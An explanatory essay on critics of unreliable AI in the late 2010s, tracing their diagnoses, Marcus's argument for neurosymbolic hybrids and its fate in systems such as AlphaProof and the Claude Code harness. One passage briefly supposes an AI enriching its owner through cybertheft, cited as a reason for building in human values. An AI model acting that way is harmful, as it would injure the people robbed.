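# Remedies proposed by late-2010s critics of unreliable AI

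## Who the critics were and what they thought was wrong

Between 2015 and early 2020, as companies put machine learning into cars, hiring, medicine and search, some researchers and writers argued that the main danger of artificial intelligence (AI) was its incompetence. They worried about systems already in use, which people relied on even though they failed in unexpected ways, while others feared a superintelligent machine that would escape human control. In April 2015 Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave the critics' position its best-known slogan when he said that the trouble with machines is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world" (UW CSE, *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015).

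Some critics proposed changing the AI systems themselves, by combining neural networks with older symbolic methods or by building in common sense. Others wanted better testing, human control over decisions, regulation, or better public understanding of the technology. A few proposals amounted to using less AI.

Much of the argument concerned deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data so that they map inputs to outputs. In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus explained the method using handwritten digits. A network consists of layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them. Developers show it many images, each labeled with the correct digit. An algorithm called back-propagation gradually adjusts the connections until a given image tends to produce the right label. Because nobody writes down what a 2 looks like, the network's success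 depends heavily on the examples it receives.

### The critics and their preferred fixes

In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), written for the general public, Domingos proposed to fix stupid machines with a better learning machine, an algorithm that would learn anything from data. Given data on planetary motions, it would discover Newton's law of gravity, he told Simon Worrall in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives* (2015). In *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (Scientific American, September 2018), he sorted existing methods into five families and argued for uniting them because each was strong where another was weak. For example, deep learning handled vision and speech well but reasoning badly, while the reverse was true of symbolic learning.

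Meredith Broussard began her career as a software developer at AT&T Bell Labs, moved into data journalism and by 2018 was teaching it at New York University. Her book *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) argues against "technochauvinism", her word for the assumption that a technological solution is always better than any other. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talking with Meredith Broussard about 'Artificial Unintelligence'*, she gave the example of a small child learning to read, for whom a board book works well, needs no mouse and never runs out of power. Where computers are useful, Broussard (2019), in *The trolley problem*, wanted them to assist people rather than replace them. She also called for more regulation.

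Hannah Fry, a mathematician at University College London, wrote *Hello World* (2018) to bring together those who make algorithms, those who use them and those affected by them. In Nautilus' *We Need an FDA For Algorithms*, she proposed a government regulator, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to check that an algorithm works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. She also asked designers to plan for people's habit of trusting machines too much.

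Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, published an essay in the New York Times in November 2018. She called for researchers to turn away from ever bigger networks and back towards the study of intelligence itself, including human cognition. A journal reprinted the essay as Mitchell (2019), *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*. Her book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, followed in 2019.

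Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, reached a similar audience through jokes. According to Scientific American, she has blogged since 2016 about the odd things that neural networks produce. In *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019), she taught readers to recognise an AI project that is likely to go wrong. She advised testing systems for bias, anticipating their shortcuts and giving AI the narrow tasks that suit it.

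Marcus and Ernest Davis, both at New York University, wrote for the widest range of readers. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, they said their book was for journalists and the general public, decision-makers in government and industry, and AI researchers, whom they hoped to persuade to change course. Davis is a computer scientist who specialises in commonsense reasoning. Marcus had founded a machine learning company that Uber acquired in 2016, and he was running another firm, Robust.AI, when the book came out, so he had a commercial interest in the field he criticised. Both men wanted programs to have a large body of general knowledge in symbolic form, some of it built in from the start.

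The critics did not belong to a single school of thought. Davis reviewed Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* for SIAM News in "Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm" (2015). He praised the chapters that explain existing techniques, but accused Domingos of hype and called the arguments for a universal learner incoherent because the meanings of words such as "data" and "algorithm" changed from one argument to the next. Four years later, Domingos contributed advance praise for Marcus and Davis's *Rebooting AI* (2019), saying that every technology chief executive should read it.

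Domingos and Broussard disagreed even more. Domingos wrote of AI systems in general, "The more powerful we can make them, the better." Broussard denied that any invention would move people away from "the essential problems of human nature", in a passage that Altschuler (2018) quotes in *Meredith Broussard's 'Artificial Unintelligence'*. She described herself as pro-technology, but she objected to using machines where something simpler would do. Fry partly disagreed with both. She thought algorithms would never be perfect, but she broadly favoured using them in courtrooms because a faulty algorithm is easier to correct than a judge.

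Most of the critics had a low opinion of the idea that AI would take over. Davis, in an otherwise hostile review, agreed with Domingos that computers would not develop goals of their own and exterminate people. Shane did not expect AI to understand the world well enough to take over in the foreseeable future.

### Failure outside the training distribution

The critics offered four different diagnoses in these works, often moving from one to another within a page. The most technical concerns the training distribution, the range of cases that the training data represent. Marcus held that neural networks do well within that range, where they can interpolate between known examples, but break down outside it because they cannot reliably extrapolate.

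He illustrated this with his own 1997 experiment. He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, where the correct output is the same as the input. The networks received numbers in binary form, so that 7 meant switching on the units for 4, 2 and 1. The training data contained only even numbers. The trained networks handled some even numbers outside that data, such as 14, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, a network returned 14. The reason is fairly clear from the encoding. No even number uses the unit for 1, so training never taught the networks to switch it on. Adding units and layers did not help. A person who had grasped the rule would have applied it to any number.

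Marcus acknowledged that those networks were primitive even by the standards of 2018, and the newer results he collected carry more weight. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers at Vicarious changed the height of the paddle in the video game Breakout, and a system that had learned the ordinary game failed. This is usually called brittleness, which means failing on cases that a person would regard as only slightly different from ones the system handles well.

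In *Ten Myths About Machine Learning*, Domingos (2017) rejected the general form of the claim, calling it a myth that learning algorithms find only correlations or that they cannot predict events they have never seen. He argued that if A causes B and B causes C, a system can work out that A may lead to C without ever having observed it. He added that spam filters catch newly written spam every day. The dispute is partly about scope, since Domingos was defending machine learning as a whole and Marcus was criticising deep learning. The spam example is weaker than it looks because new spam resembles old spam, which puts it closer to Marcus's unseen even numbers than to his odd ones. The argument about causes is a better reply, but it assumes a system that has already learned what causes what, and Marcus doubted that deep learning could learn this by itself.

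### Lack of understanding

Mitchell thought AI programs were brittle because they do not understand, in any humanlike way, what they take in or produce. She reported that Google Translate turned "I put the pig in the pen" into a French sentence about a pen for writing. A human reader knows roughly how big pigs are and where farmers keep them, and so never considers that kind of pen. She said machines had failed to cross the "barrier of meaning", a phrase she borrowed from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota.

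Marcus and Davis (2019), in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, made the same complaint after asking Google whether George Washington owned a computer. Answering the question requires knowing when Washington lived, when the computer was invented, and which came first. None of the first ten results gave the answer. They concluded that AI needed an innate grasp of time, space and causality.

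This diagnosis claims more than the one about training data and is harder to establish. Researchers can measure brittleness by altering a test and counting the errors, but lack of understanding is only one possible explanation of those errors. A bad translation could also result from training data that contained few sentences about farmyards. Shane's cases are somewhat better evidence, because they suggest how a system can give correct answers for the wrong reason. Microsoft's image-captioning product reported sheep in green landscapes that had none, and it labelled sheep in cars as cats or dogs. Shane guessed that it had learned to rely on the grass. A team at Stanford University trained a network to recognise skin cancer and found that it had learned to detect rulers instead, because many of the tumours in the training photographs lay next to one.

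The right remedy depends on which of the two diagnoses is correct. If the data are merely too narrow, broader data may be enough. Marcus discussed one way to broaden them, data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of their examples. He thought it more useful for images than for language. If the systems lack understanding, more data of the same kind should leave that fault in place, however much the error rate improves.

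### Overtrust

Overtrusting a system means relying on it more than its reliability warrants. This is a fault of people and institutions, and it can occur with good systems as well as bad ones. Mitchell thought the most dangerous aspect of AI systems was that "we will trust them too much and give them too much autonomy".

Fry's example came from the film business. The head of a company told her that his neural network could read a script and identify changes, as small as a single word, that would make the film more profitable. When she pressed him for evidence, he said that a film franchise had dropped a big star based purely on the algorithm's output. Fry pointed out that this showed only that people believed the algorithm. In a radio interview with Science Friday, she added that people also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a machine's output, so the difficulty is matching trust to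 performance.

Marcus and Davis also began their article with a "trust problem", and one of their examples shows how easily different diagnoses can be confused. Amazon's facial recognition system compared the 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and reported 28 matches, all of them false. The system made more than 13 million comparisons, so the error rate per comparison was tiny. Yet a police officer who trusted the output might have suspected about one member in nineteen. Much of the danger in this case comes from how people interpret the result. Marcus and Davis went on to recommend giving programs concepts of time, space and causality, but it is not obvious that these would help a program tell two similar faces apart.

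### Hype and early deployment

The last diagnosis explains why unready systems reached the public. Mitchell wrote that the race to commercialise AI put researchers under enormous pressure to build things that worked "well enough" on narrow tasks. Broussard's example was the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber car in March 2018 as she crossed a street in Arizona with her bicycle. Writing about the crash in *Self-Driving Cars Still Don't Know How to See* (Nextgov, 2018), Broussard called such an event inevitable. She thought the cars worked well enough on a clear day on an empty highway with fresh paint, which made them look readier than they were. The Society for the History of Technology (2019), in its prize citation for her book, credited her with showing that AI had repeatedly failed to deliver on its lofty promises.

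Shane found the same pattern in hiring. Several companies were already selling software that screened job applicants using their résumés or video interviews, and few disclosed what they had done about bias.

Marcus thought hype could also harm AI itself. He feared another "AI winter" like that of the 1970s, when the Lighthill report, a critical British review, helped cause the field's collapse. He and Davis told InfoQ that their largest concern was that AI's potential for good would go unrealised, because failures would discourage the public and easy successes would keep researchers from trying anything else. Broussard wanted institutions to expect less of computers, while Marcus and Davis wanted to keep high hopes for AI from being disappointed too soon, which helps explain why their remedies differed.

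### From diagnosis to remedy

The most complete list of remedies came from Marcus and Davis. They told InfoQ that safe and trustworthy AI needed four things:

- good engineering, with the attention to safety that keeps bridges standing and stops toasters from catching fire;
- common sense, so that a robot knows which actions are risky;
- an understanding of human values, so that an AI does not enrich its owner through cybertheft;
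- regulation, with a government that makes companies follow ethical norms.

Engineering applies mainly to brittleness, common sense to the lack of understanding, and regulation to commercial incentives. Human values don't correspond to any of the four diagnoses, which concern a machine's competence and how people use it rather than its aims. No remedy on the list directly addresses overtrust, although the authors warn in the same interview that people tend to trust AI too much. They seem to have expected the problem to fade once machines deserved the trust.

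A remedy that suits one diagnosis can therefore work poorly under another. One example is Fry's discussion of driverless cars in which the computer drives and a person must take over in an emergency. People are bad at paying attention for long periods and then doing something complicated without warning. If they also trust the machine too much, a human supervisor is a doubtful safeguard, even if supervision sounds like a sensible answer to brittleness.

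Two questions help in judging each proposal: whether it followed from the diagnosis, and what became of it. A remedy follows from the diagnosis if it acts on the cause the critic named and could work if the critic was right about that cause. Developers, companies and governments may have adopted a remedy as proposed, adopted it in a changed form, adopted it and later weakened it, or abandoned it. They may also have bypassed it by tackling the same problem in another way, for instance by training on a far wider range of data when the critic had asked for a different kind of machine.

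## The argument for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning

Marcus's main remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which means computing with variables, values bound to them, and operations that apply to every value of a kind. He argued that neural networks break down outside the range of cases they learned from, so AI also needs methods that do not depend on that range. He thought symbol manipulation had long provided such methods in computer science. Researchers call these combined systems neurosymbolic, or hybrid.

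In his 2018 critique of deep learning, Marcus proposed hybrids alongside three other directions for research: machines that set their own problems, as children do when they build a tower of bricks; closer study of human cognition; and harder challenges for testing AI. He wanted to keep deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a workshop that also needs hammers and pliers. Two years later, Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, made hybrids the first of four steps towards "robust" AI. By this he meant AI that people can count on to apply what it knows across a wide range of problems, as they would expect of an ordinary adult. Taken together, the two papers make this argument:

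- AI for open-ended uses, such as conversation or household robots, will meet cases unlike its training data, so it must generalise beyond the training distribution.
- Neural networks trained by back-propagation do not do this reliably.
- Operations over variables do, and researchers know of nothing else that does.
- Operations over variables do not learn from data by themselves.
- Robust AI therefore needs both.

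Marcus supported his premise about back-propagation with experiments and a partial proof, but his premise that nothing else works was his summary of the state of research in 2020.

### Computing with variables

School algebra can show how symbol manipulation works. In the equation y = x + 2, x and y are variables. A particular number, such as 3, is an instance. Setting x to 3 binds the variable to that instance, and the operation, addition, then gives y = 5. The equation also works for x = 4,817, even if nobody has tried that number. Marcus argued that virtually all software depends on these four ideas, and that programmers can trust their code with new inputs because its basic operations work the same way regardless of which inputs the code has processed before.

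Computer hardware follows the same principle. A processor copies a number stored as eight binary digits by treating every digit in the same way. Marcus observed in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that a processor would copy 11111111 correctly even if it had never processed a number ending in 1.

He thought much everyday knowledge had this form too. People know that if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape. They apply this to bottles of any size or colour and to drinks they have never tasted, as if "bottle" and "liquid" were variables.

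His evidence that human minds work this way included an experiment with seven-month-old infants, which *Relations between Variables* (Marcus 2003) describes. For two minutes, each infant heard three-syllable "sentences" that all followed one pattern, either ABA (such as "ga na ga") or ABB. The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables and measured how long the infants looked at a flashing light linked to the loudspeaker. The infants looked longer when the pattern had changed. This is good evidence that infants can carry an abstract pattern over to new sounds. Marcus interprets the result to mean that their brains do so by manipulating variables, but the experiment did not observe the mechanism.

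### Why a network trained to copy turns 1111 into 1110

In Marcus's 1997 experiment, networks that had learned to copy even numbers turned 15 into 14. The cause is easiest to see in a simplified network that handles four-digit binary numbers. It has an input unit and an output unit for each digit, and every input connects to every output. Each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and each output unit adds up the products it receives. A total above one half counts as 1, and anything lower counts as 0.

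Suppose the training examples are 0010, 0100, 1000 and 1010, each paired with itself as the correct output. After each example, the training algorithm changes every weight by this amount:

*change in weight = learning rate × (target output − actual output) × input*

The last digit is 0 in all four examples, so the final term of the formula is always 0 for any connection from the last input unit. The connection's weight therefore stays at its small random starting value, say 0.1.

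The other connections into the last output unit do change, but every example trains them to produce 0. Suppose the input is 1010, and the weights from the first and third inputs to the last output are 0.2 and 0.1. The output is 0.3, but the target is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, both weights fall by 0.15, to 0.05 and −0.05, which brings the output to 0. Further examples push the weights from the first three inputs towards 0.

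When the trained network receives 1111, its first three output units each produce a 1, because they have learned to copy the digits in their own positions. The last output unit receives almost nothing from the first three inputs and only 0.1 from the fourth. The total is below one half, so the network outputs 1110.

The hidden layer between input and output in Marcus's own networks does not remove the problem. Marcus showed that the weights leaving an input that is always 0 still receive no correction, and that the algorithm still adjusts the weights into each output unit using only that unit's error. What the first three output units learn about copying therefore does not carry over to the fourth. He added that the algorithm is working correctly. A final 1 never occurs in the training data, so predicting a final 0 is a mathematically sound inference, though people make a different one.

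Marcus tested whether the last unit had failed only because it had never been used in training. He gave a network an extra input that switched it between copying a number and inverting it (turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1). He trained it to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, but to copy only those ending in 0. The training now included both values of the last input unit, but the network still failed to copy 1111. A network of this kind will copy on a unit only after training on examples of copying on that unit.

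### What the experiment leaves open

The result depends on how the network represents numbers. Marcus himself pointed out that if a single input unit represents the whole number, taking the value 6 for six and 7 for seven, training only has to find one weight. Once that weight is 1, the network copies odd numbers as easily as even ones. But such a network can learn very little else. It cannot, for example, learn to match people in a phone book with their telephone numbers.

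Later researchers found other ways around the problem. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes four ways to learn the identity function from even numbers alone. One converts the binary digits into a single number and fits a straight line. Another uses convolution, which applies the same weights at every position, so that what the network learns about one digit applies to the rest. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) tested a related task, in which networks learned to give high ratings to words made of two identical letters, such as AA. With one of three letter encodings, the networks extended the rule imperfectly to letters they had not seen. With the other two, they failed completely, although they had learned the training examples almost perfectly.

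With a suitable design, some neural networks can generalise outside their training data on some tasks. Marcus accepted that convolution solves one class of problem, such as recognising an object that has moved to another part of an image, but denied that it was a general solution.

The successful designs lend him some support. Convolution works on the copying task because someone decided in advance to treat all digits the same way. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) explains why this matters. A network's inputs and outputs are separate spaces, and the task itself need not specify which output corresponds to which input. People who see two rows of digits notice at once that they match, and the network needs some equivalent of that assumption. This is a reason to build useful assumptions into AI, but they can be built in through wiring as well as through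 explicit symbols.

A second difficulty is that Marcus used a narrow idea to support a much broader one. In 1998 he defined the "training space" as the set of inputs in which every feature has a value that appeared somewhere in the training examples. If a network was trained on 101 and 011, then 111 is inside the space, even though it was not a training example. By 2020 he was treating this space as equivalent to the training distribution, but an unusual combination of familiar features can be inside the space and outside the distribution. One of his examples was an image classifier that failed to recognise a school bus lying on its side in the snow. Such a picture need not contain any pixel value that was missing from training, so the proof about unused units does not explain the failure. Evidence of brittleness in cases like this has to come from testing the systems.

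For evidence about language models, Marcus relied on tests of GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI that dates from 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, a newer type of neural network than those he had used in the 1990s. He gave it the beginning of a text and let it continue. One text said that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not collected them, and GPT-2 placed the clothes at "my mom's house". In another, six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 put the number remaining at seventeen. Meena, a Google chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2, named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite within a few lines.

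These striking mistakes are individual outputs chosen by a critic, so they do not show how often the models failed. They also do not show that the models failed because the inputs departed from the training distribution, since simple sums and stories about laundry may well have been common in GPT-2's training text. Another system he described fits his argument better. It could add a string of ones correctly up to a total of six but failed at seven and beyond. Even so, these early models are weak evidence about the much larger transformers that followed, because the question is partly how far more data and computing power can reduce such errors.

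The argument's first premise is that open-ended use demands generalisation beyond the training distribution. In 2018 Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing power, little besides deep learning might be needed. Real data are finite, so some cases will always fall outside them, though broader data could make such cases rare. How rare they must be depends on the use, since an occasional absurd output matters less in a story generator than in a self-driving car.

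### Symbols still need the right rule

An operation over a variable applies to every instance, but it may still be the wrong operation. In 1998, Marcus gave the example of a learner who sees 2 paired with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8. A person would guess that 7 goes with 7, but the data fit another rule equally well, which is to leave even numbers alone and subtract 1 from odd ones. This rule also uses a variable and extends to every whole number, but it gives 6 for 7, the same kind of mistake the networks made.

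Symbol manipulation therefore ensures that a system applies a rule consistently, but does not determine how the system finds the rule. Marcus accepted this, which is why he wanted to keep deep learning. He wrote that the machinery of variables does not by itself explain learning, though examples in his own paper suggest that this is slightly overstated. He praised Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature that works out a short program from examples, as a symbolic system that often does better than neural networks at this kind of generalisation. He also mentioned inductive logic programming, which learns rules from data. But symbolic AI lacked a satisfactory way to learn from very large and untidy collections of data, such as photographs or ordinary text.

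Combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning does not automatically fill that gap. If a neural network chooses which symbolic rule to use, it could choose the wrong one, and the symbolic part would then apply that rule consistently. The overturned bus could cause a similar problem, because a symbolic program can reason about buses only after another component has recognised one, unless background knowledge helps correct the first impression. Marcus thought background knowledge should do this, so he regarded a hybrid design as necessary but not sufficient for robust AI.

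Marcus also pointed to hybrids that already worked. His best-known example was AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that plays the board game Go. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to build and explore a tree of possible moves, and neural networks to estimate the strength of the resulting positions. Marcus counted the search tree as symbolic and noted that deep learning alone played less well. Google Search, he said, combined neural networks with the Knowledge Graph, a large symbolic database of facts, though he knew of no detailed public account of how much each part contributed. He also listed Domingos's Markov Logic Networks, which combine logic with machine learning, among the promising attempts.

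The examples are evidence against a common objection of the time, that hybrids had never worked well. They are weaker evidence of robustness, because Go has fixed rules and a small board, and a hybrid that plays it well may still fail in a conversation or a busy kitchen.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and Marcus's reply

A hybrid design was only the first of four steps in the 2020 programme. The second was to give a system large amounts of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, and some of it built in from the start. The third was to enable the system to reason from that knowledge even when information was incomplete. The fourth was to build cognitive models, which are internal records of particular people, objects and events that the system updates as it reads or watches.

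The main objection to this programme had appeared a year earlier. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that seventy years of AI research favoured general methods that use growing computing power over methods that rely on human knowledge. He thought researchers kept making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This was satisfying and helped in the short term, but the program then stopped improving, and a simpler method overtook it as computing became cheaper.

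Sutton gave four examples. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep learning replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers. Sutton concluded that AI should contain methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made. He specifically advised against building in simple ideas about space and objects, which are close to those Marcus wanted AI to start with.

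Marcus replied that Sutton's examples came from closed domains, where the range of possible problems is limited, whereas common sense is open-ended. He contrasted Go with the Apollo 13 mission, in which engineers had to fix an air filter problem on a damaged spacecraft while the astronauts were running out of air. Practice on a fixed game does not prepare a system for a problem that arises only once.

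This is a reasonable answer to the examples from chess and Go. It works less well for speech, because Sutton said the success of statistical methods there had gradually changed all of natural language processing, and conversation is on Marcus's own list of open-ended domains. In early 2020 Marcus could still say that language models were fluent but unreliable, so his reply depended on a prediction that more data and computing power would not make them reliable. He was confident of this, writing that waiting for reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". The reply also limits what he could claim for his own side, since AlphaGo operates in a closed domain too.

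Sutton and Marcus disagreed less about symbols than it first appears. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to benefit without limit from more computing power, and AlphaGo uses both. Marcus considered AlphaGo a hybrid of symbols and neural networks because it uses a search tree. A basic operation such as copying contains no human knowledge about the world, so Sutton's lesson gives little reason to exclude it. The lesson is a much stronger objection to Marcus's second step, the large store of knowledge. Even there, both accepted convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across an image, though Marcus wanted many more such assumptions and Sutton wanted as few as possible.

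### From "only known" to "necessary"

Even if symbol manipulation was the only known solution in 2020, researchers might find another, so Marcus's claim about neural networks did not show that robust AI would always need symbols. Marcus himself made a similar argument when critics called symbols biologically implausible because nobody had found the brain mechanism that handles them. He answered that a mechanism might still turn up, and recalled that many people had given up on deep learning in the early 2000s, shortly before its revival.

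His wording varied in strength. He said that robust AI "must" include symbol manipulation, but elsewhere he called the need for hybrids a conjecture and described a mechanism for binding variables as his "strong bet". The argument supports the bet better than the claim of necessity. It also supports his request that researchers spend more effort on hybrids, which had received far fewer resources than pure deep learning. Researchers can sensibly invest in the one method known to solve part of a problem without proving that no other method could.

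The most serious alternative came from Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who debated Marcus in December 2019. Bengio agreed that existing methods were weak outside the training distribution, but he bet that new forms of deep learning could do something like symbolic computation by quite different means, and could handle learning and uncertainty better than classical symbolic AI. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, was more hostile, calling European investment in hybrids a "huge mistake" and comparing it to using petrol engines in the age of electric cars. Marcus complained that Hinton had published no detailed argument for this in recent years.

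Bengio's proposal raises the problem of how to tell an alternative to symbol manipulation from a disguised version of it. Marcus said that researchers would have to check whether the components of a successful network correspond to variables, bindings and operations. If they did, he would count the network as a success for symbols as well as for neural networks, whatever its designers had intended, but if none did, symbols would have lost. This makes his claim testable in principle, though he admitted that the correspondence could be hard to establish. Unless both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a variable or an operation, advocates of symbols could claim almost any success as their own.

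Systems made of separate parts raise the same uncertainty about what counts as a hybrid. OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube used a neural network to control its movements, but a conventional symbolic program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn. Marcus counted the system as a hybrid, although he said that the word "neural" appeared thirteen times in OpenAI's account and "symbolic" and "hybrid" never appeared. Under such a broad definition, a system can qualify because its neural network works alongside an ordinary program, even if the network has learned nothing about variables. The definition also matters for later systems such as AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and coding agents, which connect neural networks to symbolic software in different ways.

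## Whether the hybrids that were built are the ones the critics asked for

By 2026 many leading AI systems combined neural networks with symbolic software, and Marcus said that events had proved him right. Whether they had depends on how the two parts fit together. The word "hybrid" covers at least five arrangements, which run from loose to close:

- tool use, in which a language model calls outside software, such as a database or a Python interpreter, and reads the result;
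- a harness, the ordinary software around a model that manages its context, tools and steps;
- guided search, in which a network suggests which branches of a symbolic search to explore, as in AlphaGo;
- formal checking, in which a program tests a model's output against exact rules, during training or in use;
- built-in structure, in which the rules belong to the network itself, for example a layer that gives zero probability to any output that would break a rule.

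One system can combine several of these. Its symbolic part may do much of the reasoning or only carry out requests, a difference that matters because Marcus's 2020 argument was about reasoning.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is close to what Marcus had in mind. Trinh and colleagues described it in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). It proves theorems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and it works in a loop:

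1. The system receives the problem in a formal language that lists the points and lines and the relations between them.
2. A symbolic deduction engine applies rules of geometry to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats this until nothing new appears.
3. If the statement to be proved is now among the facts, the engine traces the steps back and prints the proof.
4. If it is missing, a language model proposes a construction, such as a new point or line.
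5. The engine starts again with the enlarged figure, and the loop continues until it finds a proof or reaches a limit.

Suppose the engine gets stuck proving that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The language model adds a point D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can now deduce that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent because their corresponding sides are equal, so the angles at B and C are equal.

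The division of labour makes sense because endlessly many points could be added to a figure, and the rules of deduction don't indicate which would help. The language model had learned this from about 100 million artificial theorems and proofs that the researchers made by running the deduction engine on random figures. A bad suggestion wastes time, but it can't put a false step into the proof, because the engine derives every step.

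AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, about as many as an average gold medallist. Its deduction engine solved 14 alone and 18 with hand-written rules for choosing constructions, so the network added a good deal to the symbolic part. GPT-4 solved none when asked to write whole proofs alone, but it was a general model from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence of what a purely neural system could eventually do.

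AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers other branches of mathematics. It uses Lean, a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a small program to check every step. Lean shows what remains to be proved, a neural network proposes the next step, and Lean either rejects the step or returns the new, smaller goals. A tree search explores the promising sequences of steps. During training, the network learned from the proofs that Lean accepted, so people didn't have to check them.

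At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish this kind of system from one that only calls tools, because the network expands the symbolic structure itself. They add that AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a particular intermediate result, although anyone can check the finished proof. Like AlphaGo, AlphaProof works in a closed domain, because every object in Lean has an exact definition.

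### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

A year later, in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached gold-medal level at that year's olympiad without a formal prover. Each model solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, within the contestants' time limit. The models read the problems in English and wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

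This is strong evidence against the premise that operations over variables were the only known way to generalise reliably. Olympiad problems resemble earlier ones in style, but a model can't solve a new one by repeating an old proof. The result also fits Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", since general methods had caught up with a specialised design within a year. But formal systems also kept up. Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved five of the 2025 problems too.

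A model that writes its proofs in English may still have been trained with symbolic software, and neither company published a full account of its training. Developers use theorem provers and proof checkers both to train language models and to assist them in use, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper that grew out of an October 2026 workshop of the French research agency CNRS. A network could learn from formally checked proofs and later work without the checker. Marcus could then fairly claim part of the credit for symbols, though the finished model would still do its reasoning in a neural network.

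Checking has become more important again in research mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and many came with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Hundreds of new theorems lack the official solutions and team of graders that an olympiad has. A Lean proof lets a mathematician trust the argument without trusting the model, but the mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

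### Marcus's claim about Claude Code

Marcus made his boldest claim of success about Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model edits files and runs commands at a user's request. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the program's source code by including a debugging file in a routine update. The leak revealed the harness, which is the software around the model, but not the model itself.

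In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (large language model) that Claude Code was that advance and that it was plainly neurosymbolic. His main evidence was print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" at the program's centre. He said it was in large part a big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and twelve levels of nesting, inside a symbolic loop that the founders of classical AI would have recognised. In his view, Anthropic had adopted classical methods because a language model alone was too erratic, and those methods, rather than larger scale, made Claude Code better. He called this "massive vindication".

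The numbers match other descriptions of the code, but Marcus's interpretation is doubtful. Vaughan (2026), in *Claude Code Source Leak*, reports the same nesting and about the same number of branch points, given as cyclomatic complexity. This is an estimate of how many paths run through a piece of code, and programmers usually treat a high value as a warning that the code will be hard to test. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* explains that the 3,167 lines are a single function within print.ts, and repeats a Hacker News commenter's list of what the function contains. The list includes the agent's run loop, but also interruption handling, rate limits, login to Amazon's cloud service, and plug-in loading. The commenter thought the function should have been split into eight to ten modules. Much of this is housekeeping that almost any large program needs. The 486 branches are better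 evidence of untidy code than of a reasoning engine, and Marcus himself called the symbolic code "a mess".

It's also unclear whether print.ts is the centre of the program. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* (0xlumos) places the core loop in another file, query.ts, and *Claude Code Exposed* (bits-bytes-nn, 2026) also finds it there, in 1,729 lines. The loop in print.ts may be an outer one that starts and supervises the loop in query.ts.

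A more promising argument for Marcus is the quantity of conventional code. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole program, and its summary classifies only 1.6% of it as AI decision logic. The other 98.4% handles tasks such as managing permissions, choosing what text the model receives, and recovering from errors. But counting lines can't show which part does the intellectual work, because the language model's abilities are in its numerical weights, which aren't in the leaked code. The same analysis describes the agent's loop as simple. The model requests an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats.

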